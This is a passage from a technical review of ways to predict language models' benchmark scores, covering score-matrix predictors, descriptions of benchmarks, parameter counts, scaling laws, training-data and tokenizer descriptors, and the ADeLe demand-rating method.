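The first test is easy because a model's score with two examples usually lies near its scores with one and three, which are probably in the training data. In the last test, the neural network's typical error rises from 5 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Even there, the training data include the withheld families' scores on the other two thirds of the tasks and other families' scores on the withheld tasks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that in their main tests every family and every task occurs somewhere in training. The R² of 0.86 is therefore evidence that a predictor can fill a gap in a table of scores, but it doesn't show how well the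 method would work for a family or a task that nobody has tested.

The last column comes from a simple rule that adds two adjustments to the overall average, one for the model and one for the task at the given number of examples. This rule still explains 62% of the variance in the hardest test, so much of the predictability comes from some models being better at most tasks and some tasks being harder for most models.

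The rule treats each model as only a label, as do the other methods the researchers borrowed from recommender systems. The best of these reached an R² of 0.90 on random records, compared with 0.95 for the predictors given parameter counts and numbers of examples as numerical inputs. Ye and colleagues suspect that the label-based methods did worse partly because they couldn't use size as a number.

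### Models larger than any seen before

Parameter count should be most useful for predicting the performance of a planned model that is larger than existing ones, since its developer knows the size in advance. Ye and colleagues tested this by withholding the largest model of a family from the predictor's training data. For the largest GPT-3, R² was 0.70, with a typical error of 13 points. For the largest PaLM, R² was only 0.15, with a typical error of 27 points. PaLM came in just three sizes, so the training data included only two smaller versions, and the withheld model was more than eight times as large as either. The data included more sizes of GPT-3, which probably explains part of the difference.

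The predictor had also overfitted to the smaller models. When the researchers used a tenth of each large model's results to choose the predictor's settings, without training on them, R² rose to 0.82 for GPT-3 and 0.57 for PaLM. It was much easier to predict results for prompts with more examples than those in the training data. A predictor trained on prompts with up to two examples reached an R² of 0.93 for prompts with three.

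On random records, tasks where ability appears suddenly as models grow were only slightly harder to predict than other tasks, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.95. One task with a sudden jump, a kind of modified arithmetic, was among the easiest to predict. The researchers think the predictor had learned where the jump occurs from results for other models or other numbers of examples. When they withheld all of a model family's results on a task, the predictor sometimes forecast a jump that did not occur. Overestimates were a common error in general.

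A developer with a new family can avoid some of this uncertainty by running its models on a few tasks and predicting their scores on the rest. The choice of tasks affects how well this works. Eight tasks found by a computer search, or 16 chosen at random, were as informative about the remaining scores as the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Hard. A set of uniformly difficult tasks may reveal little about scores on easier ones. In one case, predictions from such a set ranked two models in the wrong order.

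### A written description instead of a task label

A task label doesn't help predict performance on a new task, just as a system identifier doesn't help with a new model. A task outside the list of 313 has a 0 in every task column, so the prediction depends only on the model, the number of examples and the scoring method. If those three were the same, two new tasks would get identical predictions, even if one was adding two-digit numbers and the other was following a game of chess.

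In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) replaced the label with a written description of the benchmark. They gave the description to a language model, mainly GPT-5, and asked it to estimate another model's score. They did not train GPT-5 further for this task or show it any of the benchmark's questions.

The first test cases were 767 published results from GPT-4 or GPT-4o on 528 datasets. The researchers later added results from 2025. For each result, a language model read the paper that introduced the dataset and the paper that reported the score. It then wrote a description under fixed headings covering the task, the origin of the data, the scoring, signs of difficulty and the prompting method.

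GPT-5 might recognise a famous benchmark and recall its published scores. Each description therefore had to omit the dataset's name, all scores and other statistics, and a language model rewrote each one to remove any that remained. Human checkers read 30 random descriptions from the first set and found no dataset names or performance figures.

Search was a second possible leak. The researchers first let GPT-5 use its built-in web search, but this made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. They replaced it with a tool that searched a preprint server and blocked the source papers of the result in question. GPT-5 could run up to four searches, each returning at most two papers.

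On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's estimates were wrong by 14.7 points on average without search and by 14.0 with it. With search, the correlation between estimated and actual scores rose from 0.69 to 0.73. Most of the useful information therefore came from the description and from what GPT-5 had learned in training. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, search increased the error from 19.6 to 20.8 points. Predictors trained on embeddings of the descriptions had errors of about 21 points on the 2025 results, even with recent embedding models.

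Predictions with an average error of 14 points are too imprecise to show whether a model will score 70% or 80%, but they can be accurate enough to distinguish an easy benchmark from a very hard one. The paper's example is two sets of word puzzles from a radio programme, one for callers to solve on air and one for listeners to think about all week. The system predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the first set and 14% of the second, and it actually solved 65% and 6%.

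The researchers also asked GPT-5 to predict results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them, and excluded any case in which its web search had found the target paper. Across 79 results from 52 papers, the average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average score. GPT-5 can't have seen these results in training, so memory of published scores does not explain its accuracy.

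The descriptions may also leak information in another way, because the language model that wrote them was given the actual score to help it identify the right experiment in the paper. A low score may have led it to make a task sound harder. The test on new papers would not reveal this, because its descriptions were written the same way. Someone planning a benchmark would have to write the description without knowing any score, and Park and colleagues note that early plans may also leave out details that a finished paper contains.

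The predictions respond sensibly to at least one detail, the number of answer options. When the researchers raised it from 2 to 20 in 50 descriptions and changed nothing else, the predicted score fell in all 50 cases, by 15.6 points on average. They did not check whether real scores would fall by as much. Among the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, the most common fault was predicting a score too close to what random guessing would produce. Almost as often, GPT-5 underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps of reasoning.

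All the results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the study tested new tasks but hardly tested new systems. The description named the target model, and a predictor like GPT-5 could use that name because its training data presumably include a good deal about GPT-4o. GPT-5 would lack this background for a model released after it was trained, unless a search or a description supplied it.

### Parameter count in 2026

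The leading commercial developers no longer disclose parameter counts. Even a published count can be ambiguous, because many models now use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. These models have both a total and an active parameter count.

Larger open models still tend to perform better. *CyberCertBench* (2026), which tests knowledge needed for cybersecurity certificates, found a strong positive correlation between size and performance. But Qwen3 14B came close to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 29 times as many parameters, and Llama 2 70B did much worse than newer models of about the same size. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) reported that gpt-oss-20B beat Qwen3 235B with about a seventh of the active parameters.

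One reason for such reversals is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Another is that many models now reason at length before answering, so the same model can score differently depending on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In the Korean test, several mid-sized models took an extremely long time on each problem, and parameter count does not reflect this extra work.

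*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarises the "densing law", an estimate by researchers at Tsinghua University, based on 29 open models, that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model could match last year's performance with about a twelfth of the parameters. A predictor that learned the relation between size and success from last year's models would then badly underestimate this year's models, unless it also received the release date or something else that reflects better training.

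The law's rate, a doubling every 3.3 months, may not apply over longer periods or to every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general tests. That is a tenfold gain in three years, but the law's rate would give a gain of more than a thousandfold.

Li argues that the law holds for skills such as reasoning and following instructions but not for memorised facts. Better training can teach a small model a more efficient way to solve equations, but it can't help the model work out the year an obscure museum opened, so that year has to be stored. Even if the model can guess the rough period, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, and experiments suggest that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

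Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and gave them to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, with an R² of 0.91. In a related analysis of 100 models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points for each month later a model was released, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would predict 1.29 points. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the active count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41.

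The way Li selected the questions probably strengthens the correlation. If a weaker reference model answered a question correctly and a stronger one didn't, Li removed the question. Li did this to eliminate ambiguous questions, but it also removes cases in which a smaller model does better than a larger one. This affects the comparison over time less, since that comparison measures whether newer models do better than their size would suggest.

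A predictor could therefore still use parameter count to estimate whether a model will recall a rare fact without looking it up. If the developer keeps the count secret, Li's method can estimate it from the model's answers, but the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. For models that often refuse to answer, the estimate is only a lower limit. The estimate also adds no information about the model beyond its score on Li's questions, which the predictor could use directly.

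## Open models described by how they were trained

Two models of the same size can differ in how much text they were trained on and what that text contained. Developers of open models often publish these details, so a predictor can use them along with the parameter count. The best-known predictors of this kind are scaling laws, formulas that estimate a planned model's loss from its parameter count *N*, its number of training tokens *D*, and its training compute *C*, measured in arithmetic operations.

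Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The most common scaling law is:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is what a finite model size adds to the loss, and the third is what finite data adds. Researchers estimate the five constants from small training runs. The formula omits compute because it is roughly 6*ND* for a standard model, so it adds no information once *N* and *D* are known. A developer with a fixed compute budget can still use the law to find the combination of model size and data with the lowest loss.

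### Extrapolating a loss

Suppose a developer trains two small models and measures losses of 2.58 for the first and 2.14 for the second, which has eight times the parameters and was trained on eight times the tokens. The table extrapolates from these invented results using two possible scaling laws. Law 1 has an irreducible loss of 1.70 and two exponents of 1/3. Law 2 has an irreducible loss of 1.40 and two exponents of about 0.22.

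| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss, law 1 | Loss, law 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 64 billion | 1.28 trillion | 4.9 × 10²³ | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| 512 billion | 10.24 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.69 |

With an exponent of 1/3, an eightfold increase halves each penalty. Under law 1, the two penalties together fall from 0.88 to 0.44 in the measured runs, then to 0.22 and 0.11. Law 2 fits the measured runs equally well, but its predictions move further from law 1's at each step. A third run at 2.8 billion parameters would hardly help to choose between them, because the laws predict losses of 2.32 and 2.33 there.

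Real fits use many more runs and still have this problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss differed greatly. Extrapolating a shorter distance did work with enough tuning, as a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss at 268 million.

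Tuning means choosing the training settings, such as how fast the model's weights change, which the formula leaves out. When the researchers tried only 4 random combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A scaling law therefore predicts the loss of a well-tuned model, and a badly tuned model will have a higher loss.

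Researchers usually fit a scaling law to models with the same architecture and the same mixture of training data. They can then use the law to make predictions for a larger model of that kind, which differs from the others only in scale.

### From loss to task score

Few users care about loss. To predict how many exam questions a model will answer correctly, one needs a second formula, often a logistic curve:

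$$\text{score}=g+(m-g)\,\sigma\big(k(L_0-L)\big)$$

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *m* is the highest score the curve allows, *L*₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises. On a test with four answer options, *g* is 25%. If *m* is 100%, *L*₀ is 2.0 and *k* is 6, the invented model with 1 billion parameters would score 27% and the one with 8 billion would score 48%. At 64 billion, law 1 predicts 71% and law 2 predicts 77%, so a difference of 0.06 in loss leads to a difference of 6 percentage points in score. The smallest model's score is also so close to the guessing score that it gives little information about where the curve rises.

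Many tasks don't follow such a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved along a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or got worse as the loss improved. The 39% depends partly on counting sudden jumps as irregular. The researchers did so because jumps are hard to predict from small models, although a logistic curve might fit them well afterwards.

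The trend on a single task can also depend on details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options and differed in other ways. The text used to measure the loss also matters. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one public text collection did better than models with the same loss trained on another. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed the order.

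In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported how well logistic curves predicted scores on individual benchmarks. They gave the curves each model's true loss, so all the error came from the second step, predicting scores from loss. Compared with guessing the average score, the curves halved the error on OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions, and on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to. The curves reduced the error by only 8% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and on the exam collection MMLU.

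### Why average loss loses information

One explanation is that average loss weights all tokens equally. In the sentence "Ethanol boils at 78 degrees", predicting "at" takes some grammar, but predicting "78" takes knowledge of chemistry. If one model is better at predicting words like "at" and another is better at predicting numbers like "78", they can have the same average loss but different scores on a chemistry exam.

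Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Salience Vector* that tokens should have unequal weights in the loss, because models with equal average loss can differ in capability. They trained two series of models on different proportions of the same web, code, mathematics and other data. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tasks such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Open models with equal average loss also scored differently on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

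The method gives every token in a validation text a weight that depends on the benchmark to be predicted. A language model with a small added layer produces the weights, and a logistic curve turns the weighted loss into a score. The program adjusts the curve and the weights in turn until its predictions for models with known scores are as close as possible to those scores. On six benchmarks, the mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

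The validation text was only 550 examples, but they came from the benchmarks themselves. In the main test, the researchers predicted the performance of larger models from that of smaller ones in the same series. They had trained two of the series themselves and had already used early versions of both to help set the weights. The results support unequal weighting, but they are weak evidence that the weights would work for a new series.

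Average loss is a better guide to task scores when all models learn from the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on an earlier finding that such models reach about the same task scores at the same loss, even if their architectures or tokenizers differ. This is compatible with the irregular curves that Lourie, Hu and Cho found, because two models with a loss of 1.9 may score alike even if nobody knows what that score will be until a model reaches that loss.

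Hu and colleagues replaced the fixed curve with a small neural network trained to forecast a language model's scores during a training run. The network received the language model's scores from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 validation tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. They also tested a version that received average probabilities instead of the full list, and one that received only the early scores. The version with averages did worse than the one with only early scores on eight of the ten benchmarks they listed separately. So much of the useful information came from the early scores, which a developer has only after paying for a fifth of the training run.

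### What the training data contained

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fuller description of a model's training predicts its scores better than its size and number of training tokens alone. The study covered 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. The study also excluded mixture-of-experts models, so it lacks the kinds of model that most people now use.

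The researchers recorded numerical features of each model's architecture, such as the number of layers, and categorical ones, such as the method for representing word order. They also recorded the total number of tokens in the training data, the share in English, and the percentages from the web, code, books, reference works and academic texts. Many developers publish only part of this information, so the researchers had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used a classifier to sort them into the same five types. For models with known data, the share of web-like text they wrote correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in their training data. Descriptors estimated this way require running the model, unlike figures from its documentation.

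Liu and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost predictor for each benchmark. They began with parameter count and tokens, then repeatedly added whichever feature lowered the error most. The table gives average errors for some of the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Always the median score | Size and tokens | With added features | Error reduction from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
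| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 16% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU, five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

The smallest reduction on any benchmark was 3%, on a set of mathematics questions. Size and tokens accounted for most of the total improvement over the median, with shares of 95% on MMLU and 68% on TruthfulQA. As in the Animal-AI study, these shares depend on the order in which the inputs are added, and here size and tokens were added first.

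The share of code in the training data was one of the most influential added features. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code tended to write better programs but do worse on language tasks, and a share between 15% and 25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Models that generated text resembling web pages did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural choices unrelated to size had little influence, although the type of normalisation layer and the way the model represents word order mattered on some benchmarks.

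The researchers appear to have selected the features using the same kind of cross-validation error that they then reported, so some of the improvement may come from choosing features that happened to suit these 92 models.

### Tokenizers and lists of components

A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, seems a promising descriptor because anyone can examine it before training starts. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) compared 29 measures of tokenizers with models' results on 48 benchmarks in nine languages. The measures cover how few tokens a text needs, how often the cuts fall between meaningful parts of a word, and how evenly the tokenizer uses its vocabulary.

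The researchers used 159 models in three suites. TokSuite has 14 models with about 1 billion parameters or more, and the second suite has 45 English models with 350 million. The researchers trained the remaining 100 themselves, in five languages, with 130 or 350 million parameters. If the 350-million-parameter models in this third suite used the same tokenizers as the 130-million-parameter ones, the study covered 139 tokenizers. Within each of the first two suites, and among models of the same language and size in the third, only the tokenizer and any parameters that depend on its vocabulary differ. A difference in scores is therefore much easier to attribute to the tokenizer than in a collection of unrelated models.

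The choice of tokenizer affected performance. Average scores varied by 4.5 points within TokSuite and by up to 5.0 within the English suite. On one benchmark, the best and worst TokSuite models were 46 points apart. But none of the 29 measurements reliably predicted which tokenizer would do better. Across all models and tasks, 19 had a statistically significant correlation with performance. The strongest correlation was 0.27, which explains about 7% of the variance. After accounting for model size, no measurement explained more than another 1.5%. Combining two measurements helped little.

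Some measures seemed to predict performance very well, but the results did not hold when the researchers changed the models or the language. One new measure uses statistics about neighbouring characters to rate whether tokens are natural units. In TokSuite, its correlation with average English performance was −0.85, stronger than that of any earlier measure, although the correlation was supposed to be positive. In the suite that the researchers trained themselves, it had no significant correlation in any language, and the sign varied. Another measure is based on how quickly frequency falls from common to rare tokens. For the same TokSuite models, its correlation with a grammar test was −0.48 in English and +0.26 in Italian. For English models from the third suite, the correlation was 0.07.

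Many of the models were small, and on several tasks they did little better than guessing. The result was much the same without those tasks. A measurement might still be useful for larger models, but the study gives no reason to expect it.

Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, instead described models by listing their architectural components. Their system used language models to invent new architectures, starting from five existing designs, and trained more than a thousand of them at sizes from 14 to 350 million parameters. A simple classifier then tried to predict which of four levels each design's average benchmark result fell into, using only the names of the design's components.

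The classifier was right for 78.3% of the 848 designs in its training data and 62.3% of the 212 test designs. Always choosing the most common level would have been right for 54.7% of the test designs, so the list of components added less than 8 percentage points. The classifier recognised none of the eight top-level designs in the test, so its F1 score for that level, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.60 in training to 0.

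One reason may be that at least half of the components occurred only once. The name of such a component identifies a single system, so the classifier can memorise that system's result but cannot apply it to another design.

### Fewer families than models

The test designs were also related to the training designs, because the split was random and the system usually created a new architecture by changing one part of an existing one or combining two. The 62.3% therefore probably overstates how well the classifier would do with an architecture from another source.

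Collections of open models have a similar problem, because models in the same family usually share their data, tokenizer and most of their architecture. Suppose a predictor's only input is the percentage of code in a model's training data, and it predicts the average score of the models with known scores whose percentages are closest. This example uses invented figures and three models per family.

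| Family | Share of code | Scores | Average error, one model withheld | Average error, whole family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40, 42, 44 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 20% | 60, 62, 64 | 2 | 15 |
| C | 30% | 50, 52, 54 | 2 | 10 |
| Mean | | | 2 | 15 |

When one model is withheld, the other two models in its family have exactly the same share of code, and the average of their scores is close to the right answer. Always guessing the average of the other eight models would give an error of 8, so the share of code seems very informative. When all of family A is withheld, the closest share is B's 20%, and the predictor predicts a score of 62 for family A's models, which actually score about 42. Over the three families, its error is 15, compared with 10.4 for guessing the average of the remaining models, so the share of code had helped only by identifying each model's family.

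This example has nine models but only three observations of how code affects scores. The 92 models in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* may likewise contain far fewer independent data mixtures. Liu and colleagues divided the models into three parts and withheld each part in turn. If the division was random, a model with three siblings had a 96% chance that at least one of them was among the models used to train the predictor. The researchers repeated the test with 50 random seeds and obtained very small p-values, the smallest about 3 × 10⁻²². These show that the added features helped consistently across repetitions, but every repetition used the same 92 models.

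Hu and colleagues withheld whole model families. They fitted logistic curves to one group of models and tested the curves on Pythia, a family with up to 12 billion parameters, and on a model that is not a pure transformer. The error was about four times as high as for repeat runs of familiar models with a new random seed. The new models differed in data, size and architecture, so the result doesn't show which difference raised the error. The neural network's predictions were more accurate, but it had been given the new models' early scores.

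Small samples also make it easy to find a descriptor that seems to predict performance. With 14 models, a correlation stronger than about 0.53 in either direction arises by chance one time in 20, so one or two of 29 unrelated tokenizer measurements should reach it. The correlation of −0.85 in English is too strong to dismiss as chance, but it didn't hold for the other models.

A predictor also can't separate the effects of descriptors that change together. Newer models, for example, tend to have more training tokens, more carefully filtered data and more modern components. Even the controlled tokenizer suites have this problem, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger table of parameters. This raises the total size of the TokSuite models from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. In the suite that Lopardo and colleagues trained, the correlation between vocabulary size and English performance came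 mainly from eight models with 350 million parameters. In those models, the largest vocabulary increased the table from 17 to 201 million parameters.

### Descriptors that predict and descriptors that cause

A descriptor can predict a score without having any effect on it. Liu and colleagues found that models which wrote many question words when generating text freely did better on ARC Challenge. Making a model ask more questions would probably not teach it any science. The question words more likely reflect synthetic questions and answers in the training data. They can still help someone choose between existing models, as long as future developers who use such data also produce good models.

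To test how the training mixture alone affects performance, Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures. The results largely agreed with their analysis of the open models. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15% to 25% for language and programming together. The effect of web text was less clear. On TruthfulQA, the model with 50% web text had a slightly better loss than the one with 30%, although accuracy followed the expected trend. These runs were small and stopped after 10 billion tokens, so the best shares could be different for a large model.

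The tokenizer study has the opposite result. Its controlled comparisons show that changing the tokenizer can change a model's scores by several points, but none of the available descriptions predicts whether they will rise or fall. A developer choosing between two tokenizers still has to train a model with each to find out which is better.

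## Language models and rated task demands

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") describes the questions a model is asked, whereas parameter counts, training mixtures and tokenizer measurements describe the model. A language model rates how much of each of 18 abilities a question requires, and an assessor uses the ratings to predict whether another model will answer correctly. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues presented the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026.

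The measurement layouts for game-playing agents also compared demands with abilities, but experts had to choose the features and write the formulas for each type of task. ADeLe applies the same scales to any question in text form. An assessor trained on chemistry and logic questions might therefore also predict performance on a medical exam, because all three are rated on the same scales.

### Eighteen demands and a chance of guessing

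| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction and learning; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences, including medicine and law; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
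| Extraneous demands (2) | atypicality; volume |

Each scale has a written rubric that explains the levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions for each. Level 0 means that the question doesn't require the ability at all. The higher levels are tied to how rare success is among people. At level *l*, a sample of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly, so level 1 corresponds to 10 people and level 4 to 10,000. (These levels rest on judgement, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates them to estimated success rates in the world population.)

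The two extraneous demands, atypicality and volume, make a question harder without requiring more thought or knowledge at any one step. Atypicality is high if the question is unlikely to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer the question. Ten simple additions, marked as correct only if all ten are right, have a higher volume than one addition but the same quantitative demand.

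A nineteenth input, unguessability, is the percentage chance that someone who guesses or follows obvious cues will get the answer wrong. It is 75 for a question with four equally plausible options and 100 for an open question whose answer nobody could guess.

One easy question in the collection asks for the new length of a 4-by-6-centimetre picture enlarged to a width of 10 centimetres. Human raters and GPT-4o both gave it a 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, its highest rating on any demand. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* lists all 18 ratings for three other questions, about a population, a Baron Todd and a 58-year-old man, and the table shows ten of them.

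| Scale | Population | Baron Todd | 58-year-old man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Atypicality | 0 | 3 | 3 |
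| Volume | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last question differs from the one about Baron Todd mainly in the specialist knowledge it requires. It takes no longer and needs only slightly more reasoning, but a model without that knowledge will probably fail.

GPT-4o produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers took the benchmarks mainly from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences. They then ran 15 models on all the questions: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Success rates ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1.

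### Reading an ability off a curve

The researchers keep a question for a scale only if none of its other demands has a higher rating. To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences, for example, it would be misleading to sort all the questions by their rating on that scale, because a question that needs little science may need a lot of logic. In the table, the population question counts towards "identifying relevant information" at level 2. The researchers exclude the other two questions, which have the same rating on that scale, because each has a higher rating on another scale.

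The next step is to calculate the model's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling logistic curve. For Llama-3.1-405B and natural sciences, about 3,800 questions remained, and the curve crossed 50% at a demand level of 4.3, which is therefore the model's ability on this scale. Its chance of success is above 50% at level 3 and below 50% at level 5, and it still fails some questions below level 4.3.

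The model answered 62% of these questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its estimated ability would stay the same. The ability estimate also doesn't depend on how other models did, unlike the difficulties and abilities in item response theory.

For the final figures, the researchers define ability as the area under the curve to the right of zero. If the curve has steepness *k* and crosses 50% at *a*, the area is:

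$$\int_0^\infty \frac{dx}{1+e^{k(x-a)}}=\frac{\ln(1+e^{ka})}{k}$$

With *k* = 1, a crossing point of 4.3 gives an area of 4.31, so the two definitions nearly agree. A weak model with a crossing point of 0.5 gets an area of 0.97, nearly double. The area has the advantage of never being negative, but for a very weak model it is not the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

The 18 abilities form a model's ability profile. Knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size, which fits Li's finding that small models can't make up for missing facts with better training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. They also did better at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this.

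A benchmark has a demand profile showing how many of its questions fall at each level of each scale. Comparing this profile with a model's ability profile can explain scores that look contradictory. The distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters solved 61.8% of the easy problems in OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, but 13.3% of the hard ones. The easy problems mostly require reasoning at about level 3 and the hard ones at level 4, and this model's success rate falls most steeply around those levels. For a model with much higher or lower abilities, the two scores may differ by fewer than 10 percentage points.

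### Ratings compared with the text itself

The researchers trained a separate assessor for each of the 15 models. The main version is a random forest that takes the 18 demand levels and unguessability as inputs. They compared it with two assessors that use the text of the question. One is a random forest that takes the average of the question's GloVe embeddings, which assign a fixed list of numbers to each word. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

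The table gives AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on those with higher success rates. The figures for demand levels come from the published supplement and those for the two text-based assessors from the preprint. (The preprint's figures for GPT-4o's ratings differ by at most 0.001.)

| Withheld from training | Demand levels rated by GPT-4o | Demand levels rated by Llama-3.1-8B | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |
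|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Whole tasks | 0.811 | 0.764 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.714 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On random questions, 19 demand levels rated by GPT-4o predicted performance as well as a fine-tuned model that read the full text. Training the predictor on demand levels took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. On withheld benchmarks, predictions from the demand levels worsened less than those from embeddings or the fine-tuned model. They were also better calibrated there, with an error of 0.038, compared with 0.114 for the embeddings and 0.121 for the fine-tuned model.

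Some of this advantage comes from the rater, because GPT-4o is much better at reading text than a model with 8 billion parameters. When a Llama model of that size rated the questions instead, the fine-tuned model predicted better on random questions and withheld tasks, but the ratings still predicted better on withheld benchmarks, by 0.022. This is the fairest comparison between rating a question and learning directly from its text, and it suggests that the scales themselves help mainly when questions are very different from the training data.

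The GloVe embeddings did worse than guessing on withheld benchmarks, with an AUROC as low as 0.389 for Llama-3.1-405B. The test design may explain this. Withholding an easy benchmark lowers the success rate on the remaining questions, so if the withheld questions don't resemble the training text, the assessor predicts too little success. Withholding a hard benchmark has the opposite effect. If the researchers combined the predictions for all benchmarks before calculating AUROC, these errors would partly reverse the ranking. GloVe is also an old method that ignores word order, so its poor result is weak evidence about newer embeddings.

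A high AUROC is easier to get across the 20 benchmarks than on a single exam because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. On MMLU-Pro alone, the text-based assessors in *PredictaBoard* reached at most about 0.7. An assessor given only the average success rate for each of the 63 tasks would rank many pairs of questions correctly, since one question would often come from an easy task and the other from a hard one. The table doesn't include such an assessor, so it doesn't show how much the ratings help predict success on different questions within a task.

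Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that the method predicts how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The figure appears to be the AUROC on random questions, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the Llama model. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of yes-or-no predictions are correct. On withheld benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.818 for the Llama model.

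### How many ratings are enough

To rate a new question, a language model has to apply 18 rubrics. The preprint describes annotating the collection as a one-time cost, but every new request also needs ratings. For the insurance company in the first example, rating a request could cost more than having the small model answer it. Using fewer scales would make the method cheaper, and the supplement reports how much accuracy this would lose.

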